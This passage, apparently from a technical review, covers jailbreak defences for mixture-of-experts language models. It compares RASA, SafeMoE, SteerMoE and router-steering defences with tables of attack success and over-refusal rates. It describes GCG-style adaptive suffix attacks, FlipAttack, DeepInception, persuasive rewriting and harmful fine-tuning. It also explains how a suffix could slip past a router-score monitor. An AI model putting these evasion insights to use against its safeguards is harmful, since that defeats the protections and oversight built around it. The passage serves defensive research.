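Similarly, the prompt injection classifiers that Nasr and colleagues broke could not block many of the successful injections without also blocking legitimate messages, because the injections looked like routine office instructions. Combining several classifiers didn't stop the adaptive attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

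To check replies, the service has to run a second model on every one, and it must either hold the text back until the check is complete or risk showing part of a harmful answer. An agent that can send emails or delete files may do harm before its final reply is checked. Each additional check also adds false alarms. If three independent classifiers each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless requests, a service that refused every request flagged by at least one of them would refuse almost 6% of harmless requests.

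### Tests on mixture-of-experts models

Nearly all the open models in these trials are dense, but two of the hosted models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are MoE models, according to Google. The perplexity filter stopped unreadable strings and missed readable ones on Gemini 1.5 models, as it did on dense models. Nasr and colleagues tested the Model Armor classifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both Gemini trials used prompt injections. Robey and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can't be assigned to either architecture because OpenAI has not disclosed which one those models use.

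A router should make little difference to a filter that sees only text. Defences that work inside a model are less certain to transfer to MoE models. Ben-Tov and colleagues' method changes only attention, which MoE models also use, so a researcher could try it unmodified on DeepSeek-MoE, where GCG often succeeds. RTV would need new layers and thresholds, because its designers chose the current ones for Llama 3-8B. GradSafe would need a new set of parameters, and some of those could belong to experts that a given prompt doesn't activate. If GradSafe failed on an MoE model, the router would not necessarily be the cause, because GradSafe did little better than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B, which has no router.

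## Defences proposed for mixture-of-experts routing

Safety training usually scores a model on its replies. In an MoE model, training can improve that score by teaching experts to refuse, or by teaching the router to send harmful requests to experts that already do. Suppose the cookery assistant has one expert that refuses peanut recipes and another that writes them, and a disguised request reaches the second. If training only teaches the router to recognise that disguise, the assistant will pass its tests, but a request disguised in a new way could still reach the expert that writes the recipe.

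Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut. To test for it, they fine-tuned all the parameters of OLMoE, a small open MoE model with 64 experts per layer, to refuse three jailbreaks. They then had the fine-tuned model process each jailbreak prompt using the experts the original model had selected, and let it reply normally. The table shows the share of harmless replies, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. RASA is their own training method.

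| Jailbreak | Original model | All parameters fine-tuned | Same model, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception (nested stories) | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

The fully fine-tuned model lost 38 to 46 points when its original routing was restored, which means that much of its protection depended on routing. But between a quarter and a half of the improvement survived, so the training had changed the experts too. The test also disrupts the fully fine-tuned model more than the RASA model, because full fine-tuning had moved the routing five to nine times as far from the original.

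Xu and Belguith argue that adversarial training and extra refusal examples do not alter an MoE model's routing dynamics. The OLMoE results suggest instead that training on replies can change the routing considerably but still leave some experts that produce answers rather than refusals.

### Retraining selected experts

RASA is the only one of these defences with a published test against a suffix search designed to defeat it. It starts with pairs of prompts. One is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbreak version of the same request that works. For each expert, Liang and colleagues calculate

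difference = (how often the expert runs on working jailbreaks) − (how often it runs on refused requests)

They select the experts with the largest differences and call them safety-critical. These experts run more often when the model complies, so they are nearly the opposite of the safety experts described earlier. Training then alternates between two phases. In the first, the router stays fixed and the selected experts learn to refuse the jailbreaks. In the second, the experts stay fixed and the router learns to route each jailbreak more like the plain request, by reducing the KL divergence between the average routing probabilities for the two kinds of prompt.

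The suffix test used a GCG-style search on OLMoE that tried to make the model comply and also to avoid the retrained experts.

| Version of OLMoE | ASR of the adaptive suffix attack |
|---|---|
| Original | 85% |
| All parameters fine-tuned | 60% |
| RASA | 12% |

This is a large reduction, but it comes from one attack on one small model. The attack is also based on the assumption that the retrained experts are the main obstacle. If refusal also depends on something else, avoiding those experts could restrict the search without helping it, and ordinary GCG might do better against RASA than the adaptive version did. A second trial should include both ordinary GCG and the adaptive version.

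Liang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. When the training data included all three jailbreaks, at least 97% of each model's replies to them were harmless. When it included only one, the results were much worse for attacks not used in training. The next table shows the results for Qwen3 after training on persuasive rewriting alone. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refuses. The figures for the last two methods come from adding the reported differences to the RASA results.

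| Training | Harmless replies to FlipAttack | Harmless replies to DeepInception | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| RASA | 0% | 6% | 16% |
| Same method, random experts | 76% | 100% | 59% |
| All parameters | 99% | 100% | 97% |

RASA gave Qwen3 almost no protection against the two unfamiliar attacks. The other methods protected it, but largely by making it refuse far more requests, harmful or not. This is a reason to measure over-refusal in any trial of a suffix defence, since a model that refuses nearly everything will have an attack success rate near zero.

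RASA had moderate side effects. Most scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 4 points. After training on all three jailbreaks, over-refusal rose from 5% to 24% on Qwen3 and from 17% to 24% on OLMoE. The method needs a model that already refuses the plain version of each request, so it may not work on a model with little safety training. With a version of RASA for conversations designed to adapt over several turns, OLMoE still gave harmless replies in only 45% to 55% of cases.

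Liang and colleagues say that they change 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, but the selection varies between batches, so RASA retrains a larger share overall. Over all of training on OLMoE, it retrained 234 to 265 of the 1,024 experts, and 86% to 96% of those were in the first four layers. Those layers contain only 256 experts, so RASA must have retrained about four-fifths of them or more.

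This also weakens one of the causal tests. When Liang and colleagues returned the selected experts to their original weights, the share of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%, compared with 92% when they restored randomly chosen experts. But training had not changed most of the randomly chosen experts, so restoring them could have little effect. Better evidence comes from copying the retrained experts into the original model, which raised its share of harmless replies from 10% to 74%.

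As te Lintelo and colleagues warned, choosing experts by how often they run can miss important ones. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity Identifying Safety-Sensitive Experts in Sparse MoE LLM* (2026) compared selection methods on five models and found that suppressing experts chosen by gradient reduced refusals more than suppressing the same number chosen by activation. The choice may matter less for RASA. Liang and colleagues also tried a gradient-based ranking, which picked many of the same experts and produced almost the same share of harmless replies.

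### Preserving routing during fine-tuning

A related method, SafeMoE, addresses a different threat, harmful fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can remove the model's refusals. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that the routing of harmful requests drifts during both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. SafeMoE periodically pulls the routing back towards that of the original model on 100 harmful requests. It measures the gap as the KL divergence between the two models' routing probabilities at the last token of each request.

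Kim and colleagues tested eight MoE models. On OLMoE, fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples raised the share of harmful replies from 0% to 62%, and SafeMoE reduced it to 5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning on harmful examples alone raised the share from 2% to 84%, and SafeMoE reduced it to 7%. SafeMoE added about 2% to the training time on OLMoE and had little effect on performance at the customer's task.

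These trials covered harmful fine-tuning and used requests without adversarial suffixes. Preserving the original routing offers no obvious protection against a suffix that works on the original model. Liang and colleagues found only small gains from SafeMoE against their three jailbreaks. They also tested SteerMoE, which works while the model is running by suppressing experts associated with unsafe replies. The table lists harmless replies for FlipAttack, DeepInception and persuasive rewriting, in that order.

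| Defence | Harmless replies, OLMoE | Over-refusal, OLMoE | Harmless replies, Qwen3 | Over-refusal, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47%, 10%, 24% | 17% | 4%, 4%, 9% | 5% |
| SteerMoE | 50%, 13%, 27% | 17% | 7%, 8%, 11% | 6% |
| SafeMoE | 53%, 18%, 30% | 22% | 12%, 8%, 13% | 23% |
| RASA, trained on all three | 100%, 100%, 98% | 24% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 24% |

RASA has an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the same three kinds of attack. The results are fair evidence that SafeMoE does not stop jailbreaks, but weaker evidence of how RASA would compare with another defence on an attack new to both.

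SafeMoE and RASA also differ in which layers they target. On OLMoE, SafeMoE got nearly the full benefit from applying its penalty to only the upper half of the layers, while RASA mostly retrained experts in the first four. Both choices could be right, because the two methods solve different problems. But a defence that protects only the layers one study identified could leave the others open to attack.

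### Strengthening weak experts and favouring strong ones

Fei and colleagues tried two defences against their own attack on the router. They first gave additional safety training to experts that harmful requests seldom activate, which they assumed were weakly aligned. Separately, they added a fixed amount to the router scores of the experts that harmful requests activate most often, so that the router would select them more.

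The table shows the results, apparently for Qwen1.5-MoE. A lower routing loss means that the attack steered the router more successfully.

| Defence | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on StrongREJECT | Routing loss on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 80.0% | 3.78 |
| Training weakly aligned experts | 30.0% | 26.7% | 3.64 |
| Favouring strongly aligned experts | 44.0% | 41.7% | 6.26 |

In tests by Fei and colleagues, the first defence cut the attack success rate by about two-thirds and the second by about half. These are substantial reductions, although Fei and colleagues write that they are not. Neither defence was reliable, because more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded in every test.

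The routing losses suggest that the defences worked in different ways. Training the weakly aligned experts left the routing loss almost unchanged, so the attack apparently still reached the experts it targeted, but they were less likely to answer. The remaining successes could come from experts that the extra training missed or did not change enough.

Favouring the strongly aligned experts disrupted the steering, but over 40% of attacks still succeeded. One explanation is that some of the favoured experts respond to the subject of harmful requests, just as the expert in the earlier example responds to nut words. *RASET* (2026) found that adding an instruction to refuse left the routing of coding and translation requests largely unchanged, while changing the topic shifted it substantially. Refusal may also depend on parts of the model outside the experts. According to *How Fragile Is Safety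 Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), Marbut and colleagues found that the refusal signal in MoE models did not coincide with expert routing and concluded that attention plays a substantial role.

Both defences have drawbacks, which Fei and colleagues describe but do not measure. Retraining many experts takes computation and may make them less specialised. Favouring a fixed group also affects harmless prompts, because the added score applies to every input. In the cookery assistant, an expert that turns replies into refusals would run more often for requests about ginger biscuits as well as peanut biscuits, replacing an expert that might have written a better recipe.

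It is unclear whether Fei and colleagues repeated their search against the defended models, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often. A repeat trial should report over-refusal and ordinary accuracy alongside the ASR, to show whether the gains justify any loss of usefulness.

### Spreading refusal over more experts

Xu and Belguith propose, but have not tested, adding a penalty during training when refusal depends on too few experts. The aim is to build redundancy into refusal, so that a suffix would have to steer tokens away from many experts at once.

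The benefit depends on how training spreads the behaviour. Suppose the cookery assistant refuses when its experts contribute a total refusal score of at least 6. If one expert contributes 10 and the others contribute nothing, that expert is a single point of failure. If five experts contribute 2 each, the assistant still refuses after losing two of them, but losing a third lowers the score to 4. If each of the five could contribute 6 on its own, the assistant would still refuse with only one left. A training penalty that only equalises the contributions would produce five experts that contribute 2 each, not five that could each contribute 6.

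A suffix may not have to divert tokens from five capable experts separately, because the router scores all the experts in a layer from the same activation. One change to that activation could lower all five scores together, in which case the extra experts would add little protection. If the suffix instead had an independent 50% chance of diverting tokens from each expert, it would avoid all five only 3% of the time.

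Redundancy also limits how far experts can specialise, which is one reason to use an MoE model. Every expert that learns to refuse has less capacity for its other work, and may become more likely to refuse harmless requests. But refusal could be harder to bypass if the same experts also handled general skills. When Fei and colleagues disabled the 10% of experts that ran most often on ordinary questions, average accuracy on five language and reasoning tests fell from 60.3% to 40.3%. If those experts also handled refusal, a suffix that diverted tokens away from them might produce a reply too poor to use.

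Shared experts could also implement refusal, but including them in a model is evidently not enough, since GCG often succeeds on DeepSeek-MoE, which has them. Training would have to make them contribute to refusal, and an attack could still change their output through attention.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) examined running fewer experts per token to speed up serving, and its results suggest that current models have limited redundancy. The study kept about two-thirds of the normally selected experts and tested nine models with a prompt that forbids refusals. Harmful compliance rose from 46.6% to 65.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 points on OLMoE and by 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 2 points on all three. The other six models showed no significant increase, and two of them became safer.

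None of the three affected models rescales its router weights after selecting experts. Dropping an expert therefore also reduces the total contribution of the routed experts, which could account for some of the lost refusals. The study is thus weaker evidence about individual safety experts than it first appears.

Potraghloo and colleagues largely removed the increase by running all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply. They did not test adversarial suffixes, but their results are relevant to any defence that relies on routing. If a company tests a model with eight experts per token but serves it with six, it has not tested the configuration its customers use.

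### Monitoring the router

Xu and Belguith also suggest checking the router scores for anomalies before the model begins its reply, but this proposal is untested too. In their attack, the probabilities of the safety experts often fell by more than 25% at the last token of the prompt, a drop that a small classifier might detect. Like the RTV detector, the check should need little extra computation.

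The nearest evidence comes from activations other than router scores. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports recognisable patterns in models' internal representations of jailbreak prompts. Router scores contain less information than the activations they are calculated from, because a typical router computes each score as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and there are usually far fewer experts than coordinates. Two prompts can therefore have identical scores but different activations. A suffix that suppressed refusal through attention, without changing the scores much, could escape a monitor that relies on them.

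*RASET* found that routing follows the topic closely, so a monitor might also flag a harmless prompt on an unusual subject, or miss a jailbreak on a subject that is routed like everyday requests. Comparing each prompt with others on the same topic could help, though the service would need enough examples from each topic. Some methods of serving several requests together also let one user's request affect which experts run for another's, so a threshold chosen by testing prompts one at a time might stop working as traffic changes.

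An adaptive test would need a new suffix search against the model and monitor together, by an attacker who knows the classifier and its threshold. An attack counts as a success only if the monitor accepts the prompt and the complete reply is harmful. The test should use several starting texts and count requests for which the search fails. It should also include ordinary GCG and readable jailbreaks, because neither has to produce the routing changes that Xu and Belguith observed in their attack.

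The tester should fix the threshold before the attacks begin and measure false alarms on real conversations, including long ones, code and several languages. Testing harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones would show whether the monitor had only learned to recognise topics. Comparing the monitor with a detector that reads the same model's full activations, set to the same false alarm rate, would show whether monitoring the router has any advantage.
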